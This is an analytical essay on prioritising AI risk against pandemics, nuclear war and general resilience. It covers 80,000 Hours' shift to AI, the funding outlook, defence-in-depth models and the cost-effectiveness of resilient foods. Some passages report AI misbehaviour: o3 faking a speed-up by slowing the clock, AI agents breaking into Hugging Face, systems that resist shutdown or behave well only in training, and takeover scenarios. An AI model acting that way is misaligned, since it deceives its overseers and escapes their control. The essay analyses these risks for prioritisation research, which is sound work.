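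How much a delay matters depends on how much time is left. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal that 80,000 Hours published in November 2026, Rodriguez argues that AI companies could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. Rodriguez repeats a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving: someone who has a year left and needs three months to change fields has nine useful months, and waiting one more month wastes over a tenth of them. With ten years left, the same delay would waste less than 1% of the useful time.

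Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030. But by November, Rodriguez thought 2027 might be the last year in which most people could make a difference, partly because even some former sceptics now expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically.

The urgency argument is therefore stronger than it was in 2025, but it supports only some kinds of work. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies, policies that governments can adopt quickly, and research that will produce useful results soon. The argument is weak for a student who needs five years of training if the deadline is one year away. Urgency also does not show that the risk is large. It makes early work more valuable only if the risk is serious and the work could reduce it.

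### The risk is large

The 80,000 Hours guide relies mostly on expert opinion to estimate the size of the risk. It cites the survey of AI researchers that RAND also used, which gave a median of about 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and adds two higher figures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. The guide points out that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about 80 million lives, without counting future generations.

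In a 2022 online discussion among effective altruists about whether AI is the biggest existential risk, one participant made an argument that needs fewer estimates. Nuclear war has been possible for decades and has not happened, which puts a rough upper limit on its probability. Nobody had yet built AGI, so there was no similar record to limit the risk from AI.

The limit on the risk of nuclear war is loose, however. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk had been a steady 2% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been about 20%, so the record is compatible with a risk that high. Over a century, a 2% annual risk gives an 87% chance of nuclear war. The record is much stronger evidence against a steady risk of 10% a year, because the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would then have been about 1 in 5,000.

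Nuclear war ranks low in Ord's table mainly because he expects humanity to recover from it, and the lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is not evidence about whether humanity would recover. The lack of a limit on AI risk also doesn't make that risk high. The participant who made the argument had no firm view on which existential risk was largest, and suggested that the argument would help someone who already put the risk from AI above 50%.

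The person who started the discussion doubted that anyone had shown AI to be a larger risk than every other. They were not sure that transformative AI would arrive this century, because companies might prefer a collection of narrow systems to one general system with known dangers. Someone replied that risks can be ranked without a direct comparison, just as a person who learns from one friend that a coin has two sides and from another that a die has six can work out that tails is more likely than a one. The first person answered that coins and dice are simple mathematical objects, whereas estimates of existential risk depend on sketchy assumptions.

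The doubt about narrow systems is now much weaker, since the leading companies sell general-purpose AI and are trying to build systems that can do almost any office job. The doubt about the estimates remains. The evidence is good enough to put AI among the largest existential risks, but its exact rank still depends on whose estimates one accepts.

### AI will affect every other risk

80,000 Hours argues that AI might affect every problem on its list, so people devoted to another cause should consider how AI will affect that cause. According to the guide, tests show that recent models could already help a non-specialist build a bioweapon.

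This is a good reason for people in every field to learn about AI, but a weaker reason to leave their fields. If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, early detection of new diseases becomes more valuable, and a biosecurity specialist may be the best person to work on it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours had announced its decision, a commenter similarly argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whatever they believe about AI. A staff member agreed that such work remained very important and said that much of it fell within the new strategy.

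### There is a technical problem to work on

Another argument from the 2022 discussion is that AI alignment is a single, fairly specific technical problem that one solution might fully resolve, whereas nobody expects one discovery to end the danger of nuclear war.

The guide divides the problem into four parts:

- Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They adjust its trillions of internal numbers to encourage behaviour that looks good, without being able to check the motives behind it.
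- A system that pursues long-term goals has reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal.
- The system may find shortcuts. When a user asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, it slowed the computer's clock so that the program only appeared to have sped up.
- A system that can tell when it is in training may behave well until the training ends.

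A clear description of the AI problem helps researchers divide up the work, but the problem is still hard. The 80,000 Hours guide says that progress is much harder to measure on AI than on pandemics or global health, and that experts disagree radically about what to do. It calls pandemic prevention "unusually solvable". Governments could test waste water for new pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and install ultraviolet lights that sterilise indoor air. On tractability alone, the guide's evidence seems to favour work on pandemics.

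The current ranking also gives less reason to hope for a single solution. Concentration of power, the second problem on the list, would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Dictators today need many loyal soldiers, but one person might be able to control an army of obedient machines.

### Few people work on it

The guide estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and that only tens focus on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours puts the total for all AI risks at under 10,000. The guide also puts annual spending at about $1 billion for AI alignment and control, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change.

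These comparisons depend on what counts as relevant spending. On its ranking page, 80,000 Hours estimates that only $1–2 billion a year goes to preventing engineered pandemics. By that figure, AI is hardly more neglected in funding than engineered pandemics.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

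If a quarter of the projected $40 billion were added to current spending, the total would rise from about $1 billion a year to $11 billion. Under 80,000 Hours' usual assumption that each doubling of spending produces about the same progress, an extra dollar would then do an eleventh as much good as it does now.

The shortage of people is harder to fix. Rodriguez says many AI safety organisations cannot find the staff they need to grow, while "serious money" is waiting for good projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety projects, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The neglectedness argument therefore still holds for capable workers and founders, but it is weakening for donors. The guide accepts that AI risk has become less neglected, and suggests some people could do more good on newer problems, such as the moral status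 of digital minds.

The new money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most (perhaps 80%) of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent would have guessed a chance of at least 10%. Since many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, a crash would shrink the field's budget. According to another comment, funding might matter less in that case, presumably because AI progress would have slowed too.

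### Why Coefficient Giving spreads its money

In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Most of it came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple took an early interest in AI risk and gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. But global health has received the largest share of their giving so far, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

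That share is growing. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and it later raised the sum to $1 billion. It expects other donors to give much more, so it wants to fill the best funding gaps now and help charities prepare for larger budgets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that some of the funder's investment gains would pay for mosquito nets. Growth in AI can therefore bring more money to unrelated causes.

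Grants for AI safety can still be large for the field. One $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other large funders also group AI with related risks. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including protecting power grids and hospitals.

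Berger sees more good opportunities than before in several fields, partly because of new technology and partly because governments have cut development aid. A funder with more than $1 billion a year also has a stronger reason to spread its money than a small careers organisation has to spread its staff, because a large budget can exhaust the best projects in one field. 80,000 Hours accepts that diminishing returns are a reason for a large group of people to spread out across fields, but says a small team like its own gains from focus.

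An older reason for not concentrating on AI is that a disaster with survivors could still damage the distant future. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that funders who care about the distant future should try to prevent catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that kill everyone. For almost every hazard, a disaster that leaves survivors is much more likely than one that doesn't. Civilisation would probably recover, but nobody understands the causes of modern progress well enough to be sure. Survivors might lose the scientific institutions they needed, or stay weakened for so long that another disaster killed them all.

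An invented example shows how the two kinds of disaster could matter equally. If there is a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a 2% chance that civilisation would never recover from such a pandemic, the existential risk is 0.1%, the same as from a second kind of pandemic that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

Beckstead thought AI might be the exception because a misaligned superintelligence could cause extinction directly, but he was unsure, since people might be more likely to misuse advanced AI in a way that humanity survived. The forecasting tournament seven years later gave the exception some support, because both groups of forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. Beckstead's argument therefore raises the priority of pandemics and nuclear war without lowering the estimated risk from AI.

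80,000 Hours' and Coefficient Giving's opinions on AI are not independent. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, and 80,000 Hours draws on Coefficient Giving's research when ranking problems.

### Objections from within the community

The commenter who defended nuclear and biosecurity work also wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI programme under a separate name. They argued that the organisation had spent 13 years building a trusted service for people with many different priorities, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace it. The staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the main question was how to use its existing staff and site. They said the old site did not show how urgent the organisation thought AI was. They conceded that a narrower focus might lose some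 of the traditional audience and so even reduce the organisation's influence on AI.

Others feared the organisation would lose credibility if AI stopped improving before it transformed society. Progress since then has made such a stall less likely. Keeping the old priorities also carried a reputational risk, because an adviser that believed AGI was close but didn't change its priorities would look careless if AGI arrived.

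Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of treating the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler, who works there, answered that organisations have always had to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That explains why specialising is reasonable, but the critic has a point, because an organisation that has stopped investigating other problems is less likely to discover that one of them should rank above AI.

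Some community members also objected to the process. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepts that the change may be justified but complains that 80,000 Hours made it without enough openness or consultation. *Should 80 000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes 80,000 Hours' published account of how it works, which says that it sends major research to outside reviewers and regularly surveys experts and advisers "who share our values". Such advisers can find mistakes in the reasoning, but they are less likely to challenge the moral assumptions behind the ranking.

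## The case for general resilience and whether it works against AI

80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both start from a list of hazards and ask which most deserves additional time or money. Some researchers distrust any such list because it may leave out the most important threat. They would put more effort into general resilience, which would help people withstand and recover from many kinds of catastrophe.

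### The argument for putting resilience first

The argument has four premises:

1. Some serious threats are unknown, and nobody can make specific preparations for them.
2. Probability estimates for many known threats are unreliable, so a ranking based on them may be wrong.
3. Many hazards harm people by damaging the same systems, such as food, power and trade.
4. A measure that protects one of these systems can therefore help against many hazards, including some that nobody has thought of.

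Supporters conclude that general resilience should come before threat-specific preparation, or at least get a much larger share of the effort than it does now.

Karim Jebari of Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology bases the case for general resilience on unknown threats in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015). Jebari uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for a rare and damaging event that nobody expected. Most research on existential risk deals with familiar hazards, partly because it is easier to think about preventing a nuclear war than something unspecified. But a calculation over a fixed list of outcomes cannot account for one that is missing from the list. The economists Barth and Schreft make the same argument about banking crises in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (2025). They reason that nobody can prevent an "unknown unknown",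 so regulators should make the financial system better able to survive one.

Jebari borrows a method from engineering. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they did not foresee, so they give up some performance for safety. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, they might allow only 50 or even 10. This *safety factor* helps whatever the cause of the trouble. Humanity already has one, because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. Engineers also build several independent *safety barriers*, each able to prevent disaster by itself, as a medieval castle had both a moat and high walls.

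Jebari's proposed barrier for humanity is an underground refuge that is always occupied, because people who fled to an empty shelter during a pandemic could bring the disease with them. A government would pick about 150 people aged 18 to 40 at random, as for jury duty, and replace them every year or so. The refuge would have a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and supplies for decades. Jebari uses a $2 billion nuclear submarine as a guide to the cost, and points out that even a refuge ten times as expensive would be far cheaper than a Moon colony, which might cost $700 billion for 80 people.

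Another reason to favour resilience is that probabilities are unreliable. Igor Linkov, a risk analyst with the US Army Corps of Engineers, explained this in MPR News' *Ebola battlers can learn from Venice's response to black death* (2014). Engineers choose the height of a flood barrier using a forecast of likely storm surges, so the barrier may be useless if the forecast is wrong or the disaster isn't a flood. Linkov wanted countermeasures that would help people recover quickly from whatever happened.

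*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for the third premise. It is also the source of the framework of failing systems, spread and failed prevention that Sundaram and Mani describe. The paper maps eight scenarios, from asteroid impacts to weaponised AI, onto the systems each would damage and the ways the damage would spread. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten the food supply in the same way, so food production without sunlight may deserve more attention than people who study only one of these risks would give it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues) goes further and traces much of the danger to hazards and weaknesses that the global system itself produces.

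Some measures would help people rebuild afterwards. In *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, Maher and Baum (2013) write that survivors may live in small communities with no access to global trade and lose much of what their societies knew. They suggest storing food where people are likely to survive, such as the rural highlands of the equatorial Andes, and building libraries or schools that could withstand a catastrophe.

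These premises support spending more on resilience, but they don't show that it should come first. Avin and colleagues themselves caution that helping against several risks isn't enough to give a measure priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. In an online essay, one effective altruist proposed giving general resilience between 5% and 50% of the movement's effort, which the writer thought might mean expanding current work by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The writer admitted that these numbers were intuitions and that politicians and economists already do much of this work as part of their ordinary jobs.

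The fourth premise also has limits. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, eruptions, cyberattacks and several other hazards, found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that protect a place can also conflict. A remote island, for example, can more easily keep out a disease but may struggle to import medicines or machine parts.

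### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, supports work on resilience. But *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) concludes that the risk and resilience approaches suit such threats about equally well. The risk approach is to make losses less likely and smaller. The resilience approach is to keep a system's essential functions going by helping it absorb a shock, adapt to it or recover from it.

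If people knew nothing about a threat, neither risk analysts nor people who work on resilience could analyse it. But people usually know something, and both groups can use that information. Both can also analyse threats that are hard to quantify, because a rough estimate is usually possible. Baum accepts that risk analysts sometimes study one part of a system at a time or ignore unlikely catastrophes. But people who work on resilience make the same mistakes, and both groups can avoid them.

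Baum adds in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* (2018) that the risk approach can already account for resilience. A food stockpile makes a disaster less severe, so an analyst can count it as a reduction in risk, even if the size of the reduction is uncertain. But someone who looks only at resilience may miss chances to prevent the disaster.

The 2015 paper tests the two approaches on three examples. The first is plague in Venice, which Linkov and co-authors had used to argue for resilience. Venetian officials did not understand what caused the disease or how it spread, so a modern risk assessment would have been little use to them, but they slowed it with measures that affected trade, transport and social life. Baum replies that the Venetians did know that something was spreading the disease and that many people were dying of it. One of their main measures, quarantine for incoming ships,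 fits both approaches because it made infection less likely and helped the city cope with an epidemic.

The second example is superintelligent AI. The probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the danger from plague, but Baum thinks people can still say something about it. If an AI became vastly more powerful than humanity, few preparations would make people resilient to it. Lowering the chance that such a system appears or is dangerous may therefore do more good.

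Baum's third example is extraterrestrials much more powerful than humans. Humanity also knows very little about them and could do little to withstand an attack. Baum considers AI the more probable threat because people are trying to build it. People also have more ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, since they can change what they build.

The AI and extraterrestrial examples are a serious problem for the argument that resilience is best against the threats people understand least. They are the least familiar of Baum's three threats, but resilience helps least against them. The power of the threat matters more here than how much people know about it.

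Baum's reply is less convincing against Jebari's black swans. The Venetians learned about the plague by watching it kill people, and repeated outbreaks let them improve their defences. Humanity might get no such chance with a new threat that could cause extinction. A refuge or food store would have some chance of helping against a danger nobody had imagined, whereas a programme aimed at some other hazard would probably have none.

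Prevention can be general too. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the creation of "friendly" AI and survival bunkers as measures that could protect against a wide range of risks. On that view, work on AI safety also helps protect against other hazards, provided that a safe and very capable AI would help people deal with them.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to decide between prevention and resilience for each hazard. A disaster has to get through three layers of defence before it can cause extinction:

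- *Prevention* lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.
- *Response* lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global catastrophe. This includes measures taken in advance to limit the damage.
- *Resilience* lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe leads to extinction, either by killing everyone or by preventing a long-term recovery.

This meaning of resilience is narrower than the usual one, which also covers some of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is:

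p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. Halving any one of these also halves p. The best layer to strengthen is therefore the one where a given amount of money achieves the largest proportional reduction, which may not be the one where it achieves the largest reduction in percentage points.

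The next table uses invented numbers for the coming century.

| | Supervolcano | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the catastrophe starts (c) | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it becomes global (g) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that it then causes extinction (e) | 1% | 80% |
| **Chance of extinction (p)** | **0.008%** | **4%** |
| Cost of halving c | No known way | $20 billion |
| Cost of halving g | $100 billion | $50 billion |
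| Cost of halving e | $10 billion | $1 trillion, if it is possible at all |

For the supervolcano, resilience is the cheapest layer. Spending $10 billion on emergency food production would cut e from 1% to 0.5% and the total risk from 0.008% to 0.004%. For AI, spending $20 billion on prevention would cut c from 10% to 5% and the total risk from 4% to 2%. Raising the odds of survival from 20% to 60% would also cut the total to 2%, but would cost 50 times as much. Lowering e by half a percentage point, enough to halve the volcanic risk, would hardly affect the risk from AI.

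The high value of e for AI helps explain the cost. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Their example is a large asteroid impact, which would almost certainly become a global catastrophe. They argue that money for response would be largely wasted, so they would spend it on deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply instead.

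Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still recommend investing in all three layers if the budget is large enough and each layer has a reasonable chance of working, because each has diminishing returns. Refuges may have diminishing returns too. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. But Baum reports that estimates of the smallest isolated population likely to survive for many generations range from 150 to 40,000 people. A submarine crew, or a single refuge of the size Jebari proposed, is at or near the bottom of that range.

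The model helps divide money between layers, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide it between hazards. In the invented example, resilience is the best way to reduce the risk from supervolcanoes, but a dollar spent on preventing an AI catastrophe removes 250 times as much risk as a dollar spent on that resilience. If the same emergency food supply also halved a 0.1% risk of extinction from nuclear winter, the ratio would fall to about 19. Protection against several hazards can therefore greatly strengthen the case for resilience without making it the best use of the money. In this example, the emergency food would become the better choice if halving c for AI cost more than about $370 billion.

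The model also treats the layers as separate, although one disaster can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off as usual. A war or famine could similarly weaken the institutions that keep AI under control. Food stores would then indirectly help prevent an AI catastrophe, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

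### Why AI might get past the last layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their classification to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast, then kills humanity to stop people from interfering with its goals. They place this scenario in a different class for each layer.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the scenario's origin *unseen*, because a small number of people would trigger it without knowing the danger. Their general remedies for unseen risks include regular searches for new risks and better safety rules at institutions doing risky work. But AI companies and governments now discuss the danger openly, so the scenario fits better with what they call an accident, a harm that people foresee but do not intend. For accidents, they recommend failsafe designs, careful operating routines and sometimes avoiding the technology altogether.

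The scenario becomes global through *leverage*, meaning that the damage grows in a few very large steps, one of which could be a sudden improvement in the AI's abilities. People would have few chances to respond, but blocking even one step could make a large difference.

At the last layer, the scenario is an *agency risk*, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. A well-placed shelter may escape ash and radiation, which spread regardless of where people hide, but a hostile AI could work out where people planned to shelter and act before they got there. Jebari wanted a refuge's location to be a state secret, but a large building project leaves records of orders and payments and appears in satellite images, and a capable AI might find this evidence.

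Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that measures designed to work after infrastructure and society have broken down, such as Jebari's refuges, could improve the odds against an agency risk such as AI. This is more hopeful than Baum's claim but compatible with it. Refuges might save people from an AI with limited reach or limited interest in finding them, but fail against one that was vastly more powerful and determined to kill everyone.

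The model also covers only extinction, so it leaves out the permanent loss of control that makes up most of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI. A refuge could keep people alive under a hostile AI without restoring their control of the world.

### Which AI disasters would leave survivors

A takeover by superintelligence is only one of the disasters that AI could cause. The table compares it with others.

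| Disaster | Likely survivors | What could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to design and release a pathogen | People in isolated places, and probably many others | Staffed refuges, protective equipment, plans for limiting human contact |
| A faulty AI warning leads to nuclear war | Probably many | Food stores and food production without sunlight |
| An AI-assisted attack or a software fault shuts down power and water | Almost everyone at first | Backup systems, local supplies |
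| An AI system, or a group that controls one, takes power permanently | Possibly everyone | Very little after the takeover |
| A far more capable AI tries to kill everyone | Few or none | Very little |

In the first three cases, people would suffer from disease, hunger or the loss of basic services, as they would after similar disasters that did not involve AI. Resilience can therefore work against AI in these cases.

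Threat-specific and general work overlap most on infrastructure failure. Avin and colleagues list protecting digital systems among six examples of how to reduce catastrophic risk. A cyberattack can spread at the speed of digital communication and make mines, power plants, health services and security systems fail together. Avin and colleagues warn that a long loss of water and electricity could do more harm than the original fault. Baum cites an estimate that existing food stocks could feed the world for four to seven months, although distributing them would be difficult without power or fuel.

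The case for resilience is weaker for pathogens. An attacker with AI's help might release several diseases at once or target the busiest airports, unlike a natural outbreak. Resilience would probably still save some people, because human attackers would find it hard to reach every isolated community and would risk dying themselves.

Judging by the medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Someone who wants to limit global catastrophes therefore has good reason to prepare for the aftermath of an AI disaster.

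The case is weaker for someone who cares mainly about existential risk. In Ord's table, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids together contribute about 0.32 percentage points. A resilience programme that halved all six would remove 0.16 points, the same as reducing the AI risk by about a sixtieth. But Ord also gives 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks, and cutting that figure by a tenth would remove 0.33 points, about twice as much. If Ord's figures are roughly right, Jebari's argument from unknown threats is a much better reason to invest in resilience than eruptions or asteroids are.

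AI systems that fall between a software fault and a superintelligence are dangerous but still depend on people, power stations and data centres. Secure networks and equipment that can be operated by hand might slow such a system and give people time to shut it down. Some writers want AI policy to rely mainly on such defences. In the three-layer model, these defences count mostly as response, because they are meant to stop the disaster before it becomes global. They could work for a while and then fail as AI systems become more capable.

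A broader idea of resilience includes good government and the ability of countries to work together. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation which deals well with pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage will be better prepared for a threat of extinction, because it will have more resources, foresight and experience of coordination. These abilities could also help governments control AI. But if "resilience" includes everything that helps a society make good decisions, it also includes much of prevention, and the claim that resilience should come first loses most of its meaning.

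### Could resilience weaken the will to prevent?

People who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call *moral hazard*. The International Risk Governance Center's *Resource guide on resilience (vol. 2)* (2018) warns that work on resilience could distract from managing risks or from discouraging people who take them. Baum gives a precedent from the Cold War, when critics of civil defence feared that governments with good shelters would try to fight and win a nuclear war instead of preventing one.

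Baum expects the moral hazard to be fairly small for global catastrophes, because they are so horrible that almost nobody would accept one just because some people might survive. But confidence in recovery can also lead people to underrate disasters that fall short of extinction. Baum sees this in the common argument, associated with Parfit, that extinction is far worse than any other catastrophe. The argument assumes that humanity would recover fully from anything less, which Baum says the evidence does not support. Nobody has studied the moral hazard rigorously.

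The danger of moral hazard depends on whether people control the first factor in the three-layer model. It is hardly an objection to preparing for volcanic eruptions, because emergency food cannot make a volcano more likely to erupt. But emergency food could make a leader slightly more willing to risk nuclear war. AI developers under commercial pressure might likewise accept more danger if they believed that society could cope with a failure. In the invented example, suppose that refuges lowered the chance that a global AI catastrophe would cause extinction from 80% to 76%. The benefit would disappear if the refuges also made developers careless enough to raise the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to a little over 10.5%.

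## Resilient foods compared with AI safety research

Comparing emergency food with work on AI in the three-layer model requires cost estimates. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to use real estimates to compare how much a dollar helps humanity's long-term future when spent on *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little or no sunlight, or on AGI safety, which is research to prevent a catastrophe caused by AGI. They concluded that resilient foods probably do more good, at least for the first $100 million spent.

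Resilient foods include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might also work in dim light. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for five years, food stocks would run out and about 90% of the people who survived the war's direct effects would starve. Funding for these foods would pay for research, pilot plants and response plans, and governments and companies would start large-scale production only after a disaster.

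### Why AI safety was the benchmark

Denkenberger and colleagues thought that people who work on existential risk considered AGI safety a top priority and generally ranked asteroids, climate change and pandemics lower. They reasoned that if resilient foods did more good per dollar than AGI safety, resilient foods could be the highest priority.

A benchmark also makes the results easier to understand. Readers can grasp that one use of a dollar does ten times as much good as another, but few can judge whether a trillionth of humanity's future is a lot to get for a dollar.

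### How the calculation works

The calculation for food multiplies the yearly chance of a catastrophe by the share of humanity's long-term potential that it would destroy, the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and the number of years the preparation would stay useful. Dividing the result by the cost of preparation gives the good done per dollar.

Loss of long-term potential is a broader measure than existential risk. A 10% loss could mean a 10% chance that humanity never recovers, or a future that is certain to be 10% less valuable. The measure also covers indirect harm, such as survivors passing on worse values or becoming more prone to later catastrophes.

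The calculation includes two kinds of food catastrophe. One is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could destroy most of the world's harvests for years. The other is a sudden 10% fall in global food production, perhaps caused by a regional nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or extreme weather on several continents at once.

Denkenberger and colleagues ran the calculation with two sets of inputs. The survey-based version uses Denkenberger's estimates and the answers of eight researchers in global catastrophic risk. Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the 2008 conference survey, chose the inputs for the other version. The table shows the average value of each input.

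| Input | Survey-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost in a 10% fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the nuclear loss that preparation averts | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the loss from a 10% fall that preparation averts | 30% | 30% |
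| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |

The two versions give nearly the same chance of nuclear war but differ more than 400-fold on the harm from a 10% fall in food production. In the survey-based version, preparing for such a fall does about as much long-term good as preparing for nuclear war. In Sandberg's version, it does about a hundredth as much.

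Both nuclear figures rely on the fact that no such war has happened. Sandberg's uses the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. The survey-based version starts from an earlier study of how a false alarm could lead to war, then lowers its estimate because no such war had happened in 47 years. It leaves out deliberate attacks, and neither version includes a war involving China, so the true risk could be higher.

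Denkenberger and colleagues also subtract a little for moral hazard, which is rarely measured. Predictions of nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from nuclear war about tenfold, and arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. The removed weapons would have hit less populated targets, so the possible damage fell by perhaps 10%. From this they calculate that knowing about a food backup would cancel about 1% of its benefit. The survey-based version uses 4% to be cautious and Sandberg's uses 0.4%, but even 4% hardly affects the result.

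### The matching calculation for AI

Both versions use the same AGI calculation, which Denkenberger and colleagues adapted from earlier work at Oxford. It uses two methods to estimate the potential that AGI puts at risk over 100 years. The first multiplies a total existential risk of 16% by AI's 26% share of it, which gives about 4%. The second estimates the loss from AGI directly, at 8%. The average is about 5.4%, with the first method given twice the weight of the second.

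That is roughly half of Ord's 10%. The 16% total matches his, but he attributed more than half of it to AI.

To estimate the value of one more researcher, the study assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time anyone builds dangerous AGI, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. It assumes diminishing returns, so the first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times as much as the average of the 500 who would double the field. It also assumes that new researchers attract others, so that recruiting one person eventually adds 2.3 researchers. At $6 million per career, 500 careers cost $3 billion. The study therefore compares spending on resilient foods with an extra dollar for AGI safety after the field has already received $3 billion.

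### The calculation by hand

Sandberg's version is the easier one to work through, because nuclear war accounts for almost all the benefit of food. Multiplying the averages gives:

food: 0.5% × 75 years × 7% × 20% = 0.53 percentage points of long-term potential for $40 million

AGI safety: 5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 = 0.0010 percentage points for $6 million

The benefit per million dollars is about 0.013 points for resilient foods and 0.00017 points for AGI safety, so resilient foods do about 75 times as much good per dollar.

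The full calculation gives resilient foods a smaller lead, of about 10 times. It draws a value for every input from a range, repeats this 32,000 times and averages the results. In some draws the AGI safety field is tiny, which makes each extra researcher extremely valuable and raises the average for AGI safety. Multiplying single averages by hand misses this effect.

### What the study found

The next table shows the average good done by a dollar spent on resilient foods, as a multiple of the good done by a dollar spent on AGI safety. The percentage is the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods did better.

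| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

The percentages for the next dollar and the 100 millionth dollar come from the published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. An earlier preprint gave slightly higher figures, such as 86% instead of 84%.

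The next dollar spent on resilient foods looks so valuable because so little had been spent before. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate total spending on resilient foods for catastrophes at under $1 million, most of it volunteers' time. They assume logarithmic returns, so a dollar does 100 times as much good when total spending is $1 million as when it is $100 million.

The study also estimates the cost of saving the lives of people alive today. It puts the cost per expected life saved at $16 to $12,000 for AGI safety and $0.20 to $400 for preparing for a 10% fall in food production. For comparison, it cites GiveWell's estimates of $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes. If these figures are roughly right, a donor who gives no special weight to future generations could still support both AGI safety and food preparation.

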